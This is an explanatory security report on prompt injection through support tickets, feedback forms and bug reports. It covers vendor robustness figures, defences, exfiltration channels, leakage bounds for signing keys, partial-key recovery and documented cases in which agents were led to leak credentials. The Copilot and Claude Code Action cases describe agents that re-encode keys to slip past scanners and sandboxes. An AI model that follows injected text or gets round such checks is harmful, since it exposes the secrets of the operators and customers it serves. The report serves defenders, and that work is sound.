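Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish a safety document, often called a system card, with each major model, but the documents are hard to compare. VentureBeat, a technology news site, summarised those from spring 2026. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and in several of them showed how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score, for known attacks arriving through connected services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. However, the competition organisers reran their collected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 per cent worked, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

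Anthropic's card for Opus 5, released in July 2026, has the most detailed recent figures. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the test as 1,130 distinct attacks from Gray Swan across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for rival models on the same attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6.

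| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 |
| Opus 5, 2026 Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

In the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent in the competition. The benchmark used attacks selected for their strength, while the competition figure averages everything its participants tried. Success also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack on a coding task, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a graphical interface.

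Measured success rates over several attempts are lower than they would be if every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success. In that case, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *p* at 3.1 per cent, the formula gives 38 per cent in 15 attempts, but the measured rate is 20 per cent. For Opus 4.5, it gives over 99 per cent in 100 attempts, but the measured rate is 63 per cent. This suggests that many attacks succeed in some scenarios and almost none in others. An operator cannot tell from a published average which kind of scenario its own analysis step resembles.

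The smaller models did worse. Schneier quotes success rates for attacks within 15 attempts of 30.4 per cent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper versions of Sol. A feedback service may well run on a small model, so a low rate for Opus 5 is little evidence that the service is safe.

Newer models have appeared since July. Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5.5 more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), and its *Announcements* page lists two further models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for November. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The indirect figure applies to feedback forms, and at that rate about one injection in 35 succeeded.

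### Training models to resist

Most of the recent improvement probably comes from training. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-Red, a model whose only purpose is to attack other models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red and defending models learn together. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and still finish their task. OpenAI has used the resulting attacks to train each of its production models since GPT-5.3.

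In a copy of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share. The training appears to work. An early GPT-Red attack, which used forged reasoning much like the attack Ye and colleagues studied, fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time but GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-Red's direct injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05 per cent of attempts.

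Yet in Anthropic's comparison, 3.1 per cent of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, about 60 times the rate OpenAI reported. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI counted direct injections from the attacker that had helped to train the model, while Anthropic counted indirect injections from a separate collection. Each company also has a commercial interest in its own result. Even so, the gap is what one would expect if a model learns to resist the attacks used in its training better than other attacks.

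In the Framing Gap experiment, SecAlign blocked the familiar injection but missed the reworded ones, which fits that explanation. Training on more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. The variety of attacks matters more than the number, but variety is hard to judge without knowing what the next attack will look like.

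Ye and colleagues' more basic objection is that if a model resists only by recognising suspicious text, it has to distrust all text of that kind, including legitimate instructions from the user. They argue that a lasting fix requires models that reliably track where text came from.

### Detectors and probes

An operator can also check the ticket before the model acts on it. Rahman and Kim asked gpt-4o-mini only to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 poisoned pages it received, including those that had always succeeded against gpt-4o when it was summarising, and flagged no clean pages. Rahman and Kim call this result an upper bound, because their prompt described the exact behaviour to look for, and they did not test attackers who try to hide the injection from the detector.

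Developers combine such checks with trained models. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, 3.7 per cent of attacks succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them, across 129 scenarios. The Decoder covered this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to The Space Lab, the safeguards are probes that check what Claude reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they take effect. With only 129 scenarios tested, about 2 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Safeguards worked much less well for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where they reduced the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

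The role probes could also serve as a detector. Because a probe's score predicts whether an attack will succeed before the model produces any output, a service could stop a request when the model internally registers a customer's text as an instruction from someone else. Ye and colleagues mention this possibility but have not built it. The probe needs the model's internal state, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet do not normally provide, so the provider or an operator of an open model would have to run it. It would be hard to use on feedback, because honest customers also write like users and make requests. A threshold low enough to catch most attacks could delay many ordinary tickets.

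False alarms limit text detectors too. Rahman and Kim measured false alarms on clean web pages, not on support mail. A customer of the licence company who asks for a new licence file, or pastes in an error message that mentions a signature, uses much the same words as an attacker. The company can send flagged tickets to a person instead of discarding them, so that a false alarm does little harm. It would still need to test the detector on its own past tickets to know how many false alarms to expect.

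### Warnings in the prompt

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the operator's instructions. In the Framing Gap experiment, the ordinary policy against disclosing the token made almost no difference. Rahman and Kim also tested a more thorough version, in which they listed the forbidden acts, such as signing, encoding, logging and appending the token, and added that the model must not do so "in any form". With this version, the reworded attacks failed in all 120 trials. When they kept the list but dropped "in any form", the attacks succeeded in 39 of 80.

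The two versions of the policy differed by a few words, but one succeeded completely and the other did at least as badly as having no policy. An operator could not have predicted this from reading them, and the better version may not hold on another model or against a new pretext. Rahman and Kim could not properly test it against new pretexts, because none of those they tried worked even under the weaker policy.

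Some companies also mark untrusted text within the prompt. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and uses it alongside hardened instructions and an input detector, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. These marks give the model more evidence about where the text came from, but the role-confusion results suggest that an injection's style can outweigh it.

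### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The main argument for optimism is that success rates have fallen quickly. On the same benchmark, success within 15 attempts dropped from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for its successor, Opus 5. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who described Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully". In June, Willison discussed a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts on one person's AI assistant all failed. He thought that the laboratories' training was making such attacks much harder. Most people who try to inject a prompt through a feedback form for amusement would fail against a current flagship model.

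The opposing argument is that most tests use previously collected attacks, while a determined attacker adapts. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers and adaptive methods succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models score near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score no longer distinguishes a strong defence from a weak one.

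Adaptive attacks are also becoming easier to carry out, because models can run them. *Divide and Inject* (2026) used an automated search to generate and refine attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, it extracted data in 44.4 per cent of the email cases but in none of the GitHub or Slack cases. The percentages suggest only nine cases in each group, so the exact rate means little, but email is the setting most like a support inbox. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) had groups of agents work on the same problem with a shared leaderboard. Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker models at picking promising strategies and at rewording an injection to arouse less suspicion, so the progress that makes models better at defence may also make them better at attack.

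Gray Swan has repeated its competition through 2026, most recently in August, and has since opened a bug bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The difference between gpt-4o and ChatGPT in the Framing Gap experiment suggests that results from deployed systems should be more informative than results from bare models. PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider.

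The acceptable success rate depends on how much harm one successful injection can do. A 2 per cent chance that a persistent attacker can change a ticket's label is tolerable, since staff can correct the label. But if a signing key is in the model's context, one success is enough to expose it. Willison likewise would not recommend deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, even after 6,000 failed attempts.

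## How the key leaves, and how much each output can carry

An injection that gets the model to output a signing key helps the attacker only if someone hostile can see the output. At the licence company, a summary containing the key would appear on the support staff's screens, so the company would have another copy to delete, but the submitter would learn nothing. The automatic reply goes to the submitter's inbox, so the same 64 characters there would reveal the key. The operator therefore has to find every *output channel*, meaning every result of the analysis step that the submitter can observe, including some that look internal.

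### Output channels

The automatic reply is the simplest channel. It is free text, it goes to the person who wrote the ticket, and nobody at the company checks it first.

Public tickets and comments work the same way, except that anyone can read them. This includes automatic comments on the public bug trackers that many open-source projects keep. Willison describes a demonstration against Atlassian, which makes Jira, in which an outsider filed a support ticket and an employee later used an AI tool to work on it. The tool had the employee's access to internal data and copied some of it into the outsider's ticket. Willison recommends that a person confirm any reply an attacker could see.

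Images can leak secrets even from text that is only shown internally. When a browser or mail program displays a message, it usually fetches any images from the addresses given in the message. If an injection gets the model to include an image whose address contains a secret, the fetch sends the secret to whoever runs the server at that address. A support worker only has to open the ticket for this to happen. Rehberger found this flaw in eleven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and several from Google and Microsoft. In May 2026, Willison described a variant in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Although no outsider received these emails, images in them could leak data when the user opened them.

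Many applications load images only from a list of approved sites. The mail program Superhuman had such a list, but one of the approved addresses also hosts Google Forms, which records data included in a web address. An email containing a prompt injection could therefore send the contents of other emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

A link can also carry a secret in its address, but someone normally has to click it, as in PromptArmor's 2024 attack on Slack AI. Link previews remove that step. Rehberger points out that Slack, Discord and Teams automatically retrieve a linked page to preview it. If the licence company posts each ticket summary in a staff chat, the preview could leak the key before anyone reads the summary. Amazon dealt with the problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

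Tools that contact outside addresses can send data directly. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to certain domains, including Anthropic's developer API. PromptArmor's attack gave the agent the attacker's Anthropic API key, and the agent used it to upload the victim's files to the attacker's account.

Shared logs are easy to overlook because the person who reads them may not be the person who sent the ticket. Contractors, partner companies and other customers may have access to a log, and many open-source projects publish their automated build logs. If the model's output goes into such a log, the attacker can look for it there.

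Labels and scores are the least obvious channel. A single label or score on the licence company's status page is too short to hold a key, but an injection could make the label depend on the key, and an attacker could then combine labels from many tickets to recover it. The attacks that Willison summarised between December 2024 and July 2026 used images, links, public replies, code submissions and tool calls, not labels or scores, perhaps because easier channels were open.

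One of those attacks shows that data can leak through a narrow channel. Claude's web-fetching tool rejects addresses the model makes up, but it could still follow links on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the model spelled out the user's name, home city and employer through its choice of links. Each choice among 26 links carries at most 4.7 bits, enough for one letter, so spelling a name takes a series of choices. Anthropic later stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

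### The capacity bound

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. If each response is one of *Y* possible outputs, *n* responses reveal at most *n* × log₂(*Y*) bits.

Each ticket gets one of five labels, so *n* tickets can produce 5ⁿ different sequences of labels. If two keys would lead to the same sequence, the attacker cannot tell from the labels which one the company has. An Ed25519 private key is 256 bits long, so the attacker needs at least 2²⁵⁶ possible sequences to distinguish all possible keys. Because 5¹¹⁰ is less than 2²⁵⁶ and 5¹¹¹ is greater, the labels alone cannot identify every key in fewer than 111 responses.

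| What the submitter sees | Possible outputs | Bits per response | Fewest responses for 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no flag | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| One of five labels | 5 | 2.32 | 111 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 78 |
| The label and the score | 50 | 5.64 | 46 |
| A percentage from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | 39 |
| A free-text reply | no practical limit | 256 or more | 1 |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks outputs in the same order, from yes/no values through fixed lists to free text, and treats the first two as less useful for stealing data. Narrow labels don't protect the licence company's key while the company also sends free-text replies, because one reply can hold the whole key. Showing the model's explanation for a label would have the same effect, since that is also free text. Precise numbers can leak the key too. A confidence value with four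 decimal places has about 10,000 possible values, so 20 such outputs could carry the key.

### What the bound assumes

The figures in the table are the least an attacker could need, and most would need far more. They rest on a theorem in *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), which shows that an output reaches its full capacity only if the secret completely determines it and all its possible values are equally likely. An ordinary ticket's label meets neither condition. It depends on what the customer wrote and reveals nothing about the key. To get the full 2.32 bits from a label, the attacker has to make the key alone determine it, with all five labels equally likely.

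A password check can leak far less than its capacity. It answers yes or no, so its capacity is 1 bit. But any one guess at a random 64-bit password is almost certainly wrong, and *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) puts the actual leak at about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

Errors further increase the number of labels the attacker needs. The injection may fail, or the model may choose the wrong label because working it out from part of the key is an unfamiliar task. If the injection succeeds half the time and the model otherwise assigns an ordinary label, the attacker needs at least twice as many labels, or about 220, and usually more because they cannot tell which labels came from the key.

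The real minimum may be lower than the table suggests, because *Y* has to include everything the submitter can observe, not only the label. If tickets sometimes come back without a label, there are six possible outcomes instead of five, and the minimum falls from 111 to 100. Response time can also carry information.

Second, the attacker can guess the last few bits and test each guess against the public key, whereas the table assumes that every bit comes from the responses. After 100 perfectly informative labels, about 15 million keys remain possible, and a laptop can test that many in minutes. After 94 labels, about 230 billion remain, which is still feasible to test on rented servers. Each missing label multiplies the number of keys to test by five.

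*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) derives a similar bound for language models. For a secret with *K* equally likely values, an attacker who accepts a chance *ε* of failure needs at least ((1 − *ε*) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I* queries, where *I* is the average number of bits about the secret that one response reveals. The bound still applies if the attacker adapts each query to earlier responses. For a 256-bit key, five labels and an *ε* close to zero, the minimum is 110 queries, one fewer than the direct count.

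They also measured how many queries real attacks took, testing seven models against three kinds of attack, one of which tried to extract a hidden system prompt. Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model assigned to each token needed about 100, and those who saw its reasoning needed a few dozen. In theory a single free-text answer can contain an entire prompt, so the attacks took 1,000 queries because it was hard to get the model to comply, not because the answers were too short.

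These numbers don't transfer directly to a feedback form. Kaneko and Baldwin studied direct attacks, with automated methods that could revise a message immediately. They counted a prompt as extracted if the copy scored at least 0.80 on a measure of text similarity, and a copy could reach that score without containing the key. The comparison between conditions is more useful. Access to token probabilities and reasoning made the attacks much easier, and an operator has little reason to show either to someone who submits a ticket.

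### Rate limits and key rotation

Kaneko and Baldwin suggest using such bounds to choose rate limits. Suppose the licence company stops sending automatic replies but keeps the status page, and allows each account five tickets a day. An attacker needs at least 46 responses, which would take at least ten days with one account but could take only one day with ten accounts.

A per-account limit protects the key only if accounts are hard to obtain. Otherwise the company has to count every response it gives to any account while the key is in use, because it cannot tell which ones went to the attacker.

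*Rotation*, or replacing the key regularly, resets that count to zero. If the company generates the new key independently, nothing the attacker learned about the old key helps against the new one. Suppose the company wants at least 128 bits of the key to remain unknown, which makes guessing infeasible. The label and score together can reveal up to 5.64 bits per ticket, so the company can answer 22 tickets before changing the key, or 55 if it shows only the label.

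The licence company receives 200 tickets a day. It would have to change the key about nine times a day if it showed both values, or about four times if it showed only the label. It cannot do this because each change would require an update on every customer's computer, though a company that runs every program that checks its signatures might barely manage it.

This calculation assumes that every ticket comes from a perfect attacker, so it greatly overstates the likely leak. But the capacity bound gives no other guarantee, and on a busy form this one expires within hours. Limits and rotation can still slow a real attacker and give staff time to notice a hundred strange tickets. Neither prevents theft when replies are free text, because one reply can carry the whole key. Rotation then only shortens the time the stolen key works.

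### Why hiding part of a key may not save it

When a leak exposes only part of a key, for instance because a filter masked the middle, the danger depends on the kind of key. If the key is a string of random bytes, such as an HMAC secret, each hidden bit doubles the number of possible values, and 128 hidden bits are too many for anyone to guess. The parts of an RSA key are mathematically related, so an attacker may be able to work out the hidden parts from the exposed ones.

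An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who finds either prime can compute the private key. *Finding a Small Root of a Bivariate Integer Equation* (Coppersmith, 1996) shows how to find both primes from the top half of the bits of one. Earlier work by Rivest and Shamir had needed two-thirds of the bits. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, each prime has 1,024 bits, so the top 512 bits of one prime are enough. *Small Solutions to Polynomial Equations, and Low Exponent RSA Vulnerabilities* (Coppersmith, 1997) presents the same result.

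*Survey* (De Micheli and Heninger, 2024), a review of ways to recover keys from partial information, explains a simpler version of the method. The attacker writes *p* as *a* + *r*, where *a* is the known top half followed by zeros and *r* is the small unknown remainder. The expression *a* + *x* is a multiple of *p* when *x* equals *r*, and *N* is always a multiple of *p*. The attacker combines the two into a new polynomial whose value at *r* is also a multiple of *p*. Its coefficients are so small that this value must be less than *p*, so it must be zero. The attacker can then easily solve an ordinary equation for *r*.

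The bottom half of a prime is as useful to a thief as the top half. De Micheli and Heninger also cover the private exponent *d*, another part of the key. With the usual small public exponents, the top half of *d* doesn't help a thief, because anyone can use the public key to narrow it to a short list of candidates. The bottom quarter of *d* can be enough to recover the whole key.

Scattered bits can also be enough to recover a key. Heninger and Shacham (2009), in *Reconstructing RSA Private Keys from Random Key Bits*, studied keys copied from computer memory that had begun to decay after the power went off. Their method starts at the lowest bit of each secret number, tries the possible values, and discards any combination that does not fit the public key before moving to the next bit. Known bits rule out many of the wrong combinations, so the list of candidates stays short.

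The method needs a random 57 per cent of the bits of *p* and *q*. A standard RSA key file also contains *d* and two numbers derived from it that speed up signing. The method needs only 42 per cent of the bits of *p*, *q* and *d*, or 27 per cent of the bits of all five numbers. At about that last level, the program recovered a 2,048-bit key in under a second. The running-time analysis relies on an unproven assumption, although the experiments agreed with it. The method also requires a small public exponent, which nearly all RSA keys have.

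Any one of the five numbers reveals the other four. A filter that removes *d* from an RSA key file but leaves *p* therefore does not protect the key, and one that masks alternate lines may leave far more than 27 per cent exposed.

Elliptic-curve keys are harder to recover from fragments than RSA keys. The private key is essentially a large number, the *scalar*, and the public key is a fixed point on a curve multiplied by it. May (2022) describes schemes of this family as apparently resistant to the attacks that work on RSA. If one continuous stretch of the scalar is missing, an attacker can find it in a number of steps that is about the square root of the number of possibilities. De Micheli and Heninger put the practical limit at roughly 80 missing bits, or about 2⁴⁰ steps. They discuss secret numbers used in key exchange, but finding a signing scalar from its public key is the same problem.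 Nobody has a good general method for recovering several separate missing stretches.

Key files for ECDSA, the older elliptic-curve signature scheme, usually store the scalar itself, so the square-root method works on them. An Ed25519 private key is normally a *seed*, 32 random bytes that the signing program hashes with SHA-512 to produce the scalar. The hash removes any useful relation between part of the seed and the public key, so the square-root method doesn't apply. An attacker missing 80 bits of a seed has to try up to 2⁸⁰ possibilities, about a trillion times the work needed for a scalar missing 80 bits.

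Some Ed25519 software instead stores the hashed form, which contains the scalar and a second value used in signing. An attacker needs only the scalar to make signatures that pass verification. If the licence company's configuration held the scalar, the attacker could extract 176 bits and compute the other 80. The minimum number of combined labels and scores would fall from 46 to 32.

A log can expose a key without containing any part of it. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number called a nonce. Anyone who learns the nonce for one signature can compute the private key with simple arithmetic, so a debugging message that prints nonces is as dangerous as one that prints the key. According to De Micheli and Heninger, knowing the top four bits of the nonce for each of about 70 signatures is enough to recover a 256-bit key.

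May notes that several schemes designed to resist quantum computers, including lattice-based ones, also allow efficient key recovery from partial information. De Micheli and Heninger warn against using any of these thresholds to decide how much protection is enough. Attack methods improve, so an operator who finds part of a private key in an output should treat the whole key as exposed.

### Output scanners

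An *output scanner* checks the model's output before anyone outside receives it. If it finds a secret, it blocks the message or replaces the secret with a placeholder. It can look for any text formatted like a secret, or for one particular secret.

Searching by form works well for keys with distinctive markings. Standard private-key files begin with a line that identifies them, and many cloud credentials start with a fixed prefix. An Ed25519 key in hexadecimal has no such markings and is 64 characters long, the same length as the SHA-256 checksums that many software companies publish for checking downloads. A scanner that blocked every 64-character hexadecimal string would also block legitimate replies containing these checksums.

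Searching for the actual key avoids those false alarms, but an ordinary exact search requires the scanner to hold a copy of the key, which creates another place to steal it from. With Ed25519, the scanner can instead treat each 64-character string as a possible private key, compute the matching public key, and compare it with the company's public key. This method needs no secret and almost never blocks a checksum by mistake.

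Either kind of search fails if the model outputs the key in another form. Rahman and Kim tested this on gpt-4o with the fake token from their earlier trials. Their pages contained instructions to output the token either unchanged or in one of five simple re-encodings. Without a scanner, 56.7 per cent of the trials leaked the token in a recoverable form. With a scanner that looked for the exact token, 50.0 per cent still did, because the scanner stopped every plain copy but none of the re-encoded ones.

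They then built a scanner that reversed all five re-encodings before it searched, and leaks fell to zero. With three other re-encodings that the scanner could not reverse, the token leaked in a third of the trials. All of those leaks came from one re-encoding, which got past the scanner every time. The other two produced no leaks even without a scanner, so those trials don't measure how well it worked. When Rahman and Kim simply asked the model to re-encode the token, it did so reliably with five of six methods.

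A scanner's developer can add each new method to the list, but an attacker can invent another and needs only one that the model can perform and the scanner cannot reverse. Splitting the key across several messages could also defeat a scanner that checks each message separately, though Rahman and Kim did not test this. Their scanner raised no false alarms, but they give that little weight because the fake token never appears in ordinary text.

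Scanners cannot detect a key leaked through labels or scores. In a 111-ticket attack, every label would be a normal one, such as "bug report", so a scanner would find nothing to match. An operator could notice only the pattern across the tickets.

Some services display a reply word by word as the model produces it, so the submitter may have most of a key before the scanner detects it. Willison describes a similar flaw in GitLab's chatbot, where displaying text as it arrived let harmful web code get past a filter. A scanner for secrets has to check the finished message before the service sends any of it.

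Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little computation and catches plain copies, including those the model outputs by accident. A match also shows that the model has access to a key it should not have. For systems that must send data to many destinations, Rahman and Kim suggest the stricter approach of tracking where information came from. The system marks the key when it enters the context and blocks any output derived from it, whatever its form. But each word a language model produces can depend on everything in its context, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* applies a secret's restrictions to the whole conversation once the model has read the secret, and to any free text that follows. At the licence company, that rule would block every automatic reply for as long as the key stayed in the prompt.

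## Documented cases of secrets taken through submitted text

There is no publicly confirmed theft of a private signing key through a feedback form's analysis step, but some cases match parts of that scenario. Researchers have used support tickets and bug reports to obtain API keys and access tokens, and an email to obtain private keys. At least one attacker has used a bug tracker's language model to get credentials for publishing software. Most of the other cases are demonstrations in which researchers attacked their own accounts or a test copy of a product.

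The lack of documented cases involving signing keys is weak evidence that they are safe, because the owner of a stolen key may never notice the theft or may not disclose it. Researchers also have a practical reason to target API keys instead. An agent usually needs one to contact the company that runs its model, so a tester can nearly always find one to take. A signing key stored in the same place would be just as exposed.

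### Forms, messages and tickets

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could expose secrets in a company's database. The database, hosted on Supabase, held both the tickets and a table of integration tokens, which are passwords for other services. In Willison's summary of the scenario, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest tickets. Cursor connects to the database through an MCP server, using an account with administrative access. One ticket contains instructions to copy the token table into the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read it like any other reply.

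Supabase lets developers write row-level security rules, which limit each account to certain rows of a table. General Analysis pointed out that the account Cursor used bypasses these rules. Supabase objected in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the rules remain fully enforced, but conceded that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both descriptions are accurate, because the rules were in force but the agent's account was exempt from them.

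Supabase said that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to fool. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. But the agent could still have read the tokens, and it might have been able to send them out through another tool.

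Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. The post's author admits that his first reaction was to dispute the demonstration's set-up. He then accepted that the unsafe set-up is normal for many people who build software alone with AI tools, because they have no separate test database.

An earlier case, from August 2024, involved Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's chat messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a developer who has saved an API key in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace posts an instruction in a public channel that nobody else has joined. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search brings both messages into the model's context. The model then produces a link whose address contains the key, with text inviting the developer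 to log in again. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server. The answer cites only the developer's own message, so the developer has little chance of noticing the attacker's.

Five days after the first report, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members could search public channels by design. The reply did not address the leak PromptArmor had shown, which was from a private channel. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took it as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. He also stressed that the same method could extract other private text besides the API key used as an example. Slack announced a patch soon afterwards.

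The attacker in that demonstration needed an account in the workspace, which someone filling in a feedback form does not have. But on the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began searching uploaded files. Although PromptArmor had not tested this, it thought it highly likely that an outsider could place the instruction in a document and wait for an employee to upload it.

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Salesforce that attackers could exploit through a web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website and saves each visitor's details as a sales lead. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Noma found the flaw and reported it on 28 July 2025. It affected any organisation that used the form together with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. It scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws.

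The injection in the visitor's form submission took effect only when an employee later asked the agent about that lead. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the agent collected the email addresses of other leads and placed them in the address of an image, which the employee's browser then tried to load. Salesforce restricted where images could come from, but an expired domain left a gap in the restriction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce fixed the flaw by enforcing a list of trusted addresses and securing the domain again.

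The demonstration took email addresses because sales databases contain them. A signing key would be at risk only if somebody had stored it where the agent could look it up. Still, the entry point is the same as the licence company's. Because of the delay, a company that submitted a hostile message to its own form and saw a harmless automatic reply could wrongly conclude that the message had failed.

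ServiceNow, which sells software for handling support requests, had a related problem with agents that work together. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test in which Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni put instructions in a support ticket and let an agent with a simple task process it. That agent called on others that could look up customer records and send email, and together they sent out data from another customer's ticket. An operator who checked only the first agent's tools would have considered that agent fairly harmless.

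ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk. The feature stayed on by default, although Costello thinks organisations should have to opt in. AdExchanger quotes his view that only a human check would fix the problem, though this would also remove much of the benefit of automation.

### Bug reports and pull requests

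Many software projects receive feedback on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Anyone with an account can open an *issue* (a bug report or request) or a *pull request* (a proposed change to the code). A project can set up *workflows* that run automatically when one of these arrives. These workflows run on a temporary machine that may hold the project's access tokens, cloud credentials and other secrets.

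Some workflows use a language model to label, classify or prioritise new issues, as the licence company's analysis step does with tickets. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) notes that these agents commonly have a GitHub token and that any account can trigger many of them.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three such agents under the name "Comment and Control". ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reposts Guan's account. The attacks needed no outside server because they sent the stolen credentials out through GitHub.

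The first target was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title. The agent ran commands that exposed an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, then posted both in a public comment as if they were a security finding. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4, paid Guan $100, blocked one of the commands and added warnings to the documentation. It also told him that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that other commands could obtain the same secrets, and recommended allowing only the tools a review needs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that, according to Guan, the attack still worked in principle, although he had not tried a full bypass after the fix.

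Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps with issues, published its own API key in a comment. Google paid $1,337 and, according to SecurityWeek, added more warnings to the system prompt but did not change the agent's tools. Rahman and Kim's results with differently worded policies suggest that the effect of such a fix is unpredictable.

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection than the other two. GitHub removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned its changes for credentials, and limited its network connections. Guan got four credentials past all three measures. Other programs on the same machine still held the secrets, because GitHub had removed them only from the commands' environment. The scanner missed the credentials once the agent had encoded them. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, so the agent could put the encoded credentials in a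 pull request.

This attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot. Guan hid the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the maintainer would have seen only a harmless request. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue without significant risk. Guan then showed from the product's code that its filter was meant to prevent this leak. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem a known "architectural limitation" that it was working to reduce.

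Microsoft found a similar gap in Claude Code Action, which lets Claude work on a project's issues and pull requests. Anthropic ran the agent's commands in a sandbox, with secrets removed from their environment, but the agent's tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox. In a laboratory test, text of the kind anyone can put in an issue led the agent to use that tool to read its own Anthropic API key.

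Microsoft got past two further defences by presenting the task as a compliance check and getting Claude to output the key in a slightly altered form. Claude would probably have refused to output an obvious credential, and GitHub's scanner hides credentials whose format it recognises. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could have received the key through a comment, a log or a web request. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and six days later Anthropic released a version that blocks the file tool from accessing the files in question.

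An hour of automated testing with a leading model, without the source code, did not find the flaw. Microsoft's researchers then gave the model the program's code, worked through it with the model, and found it. The program runs on its users' machines, so attackers can study its code too.

Microsoft began this work after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. One issue, disguised as a feature request, led an agent to prepare a change to a documentation site. The change would have stolen visitors' login sessions if someone had accepted it. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which texts worked.

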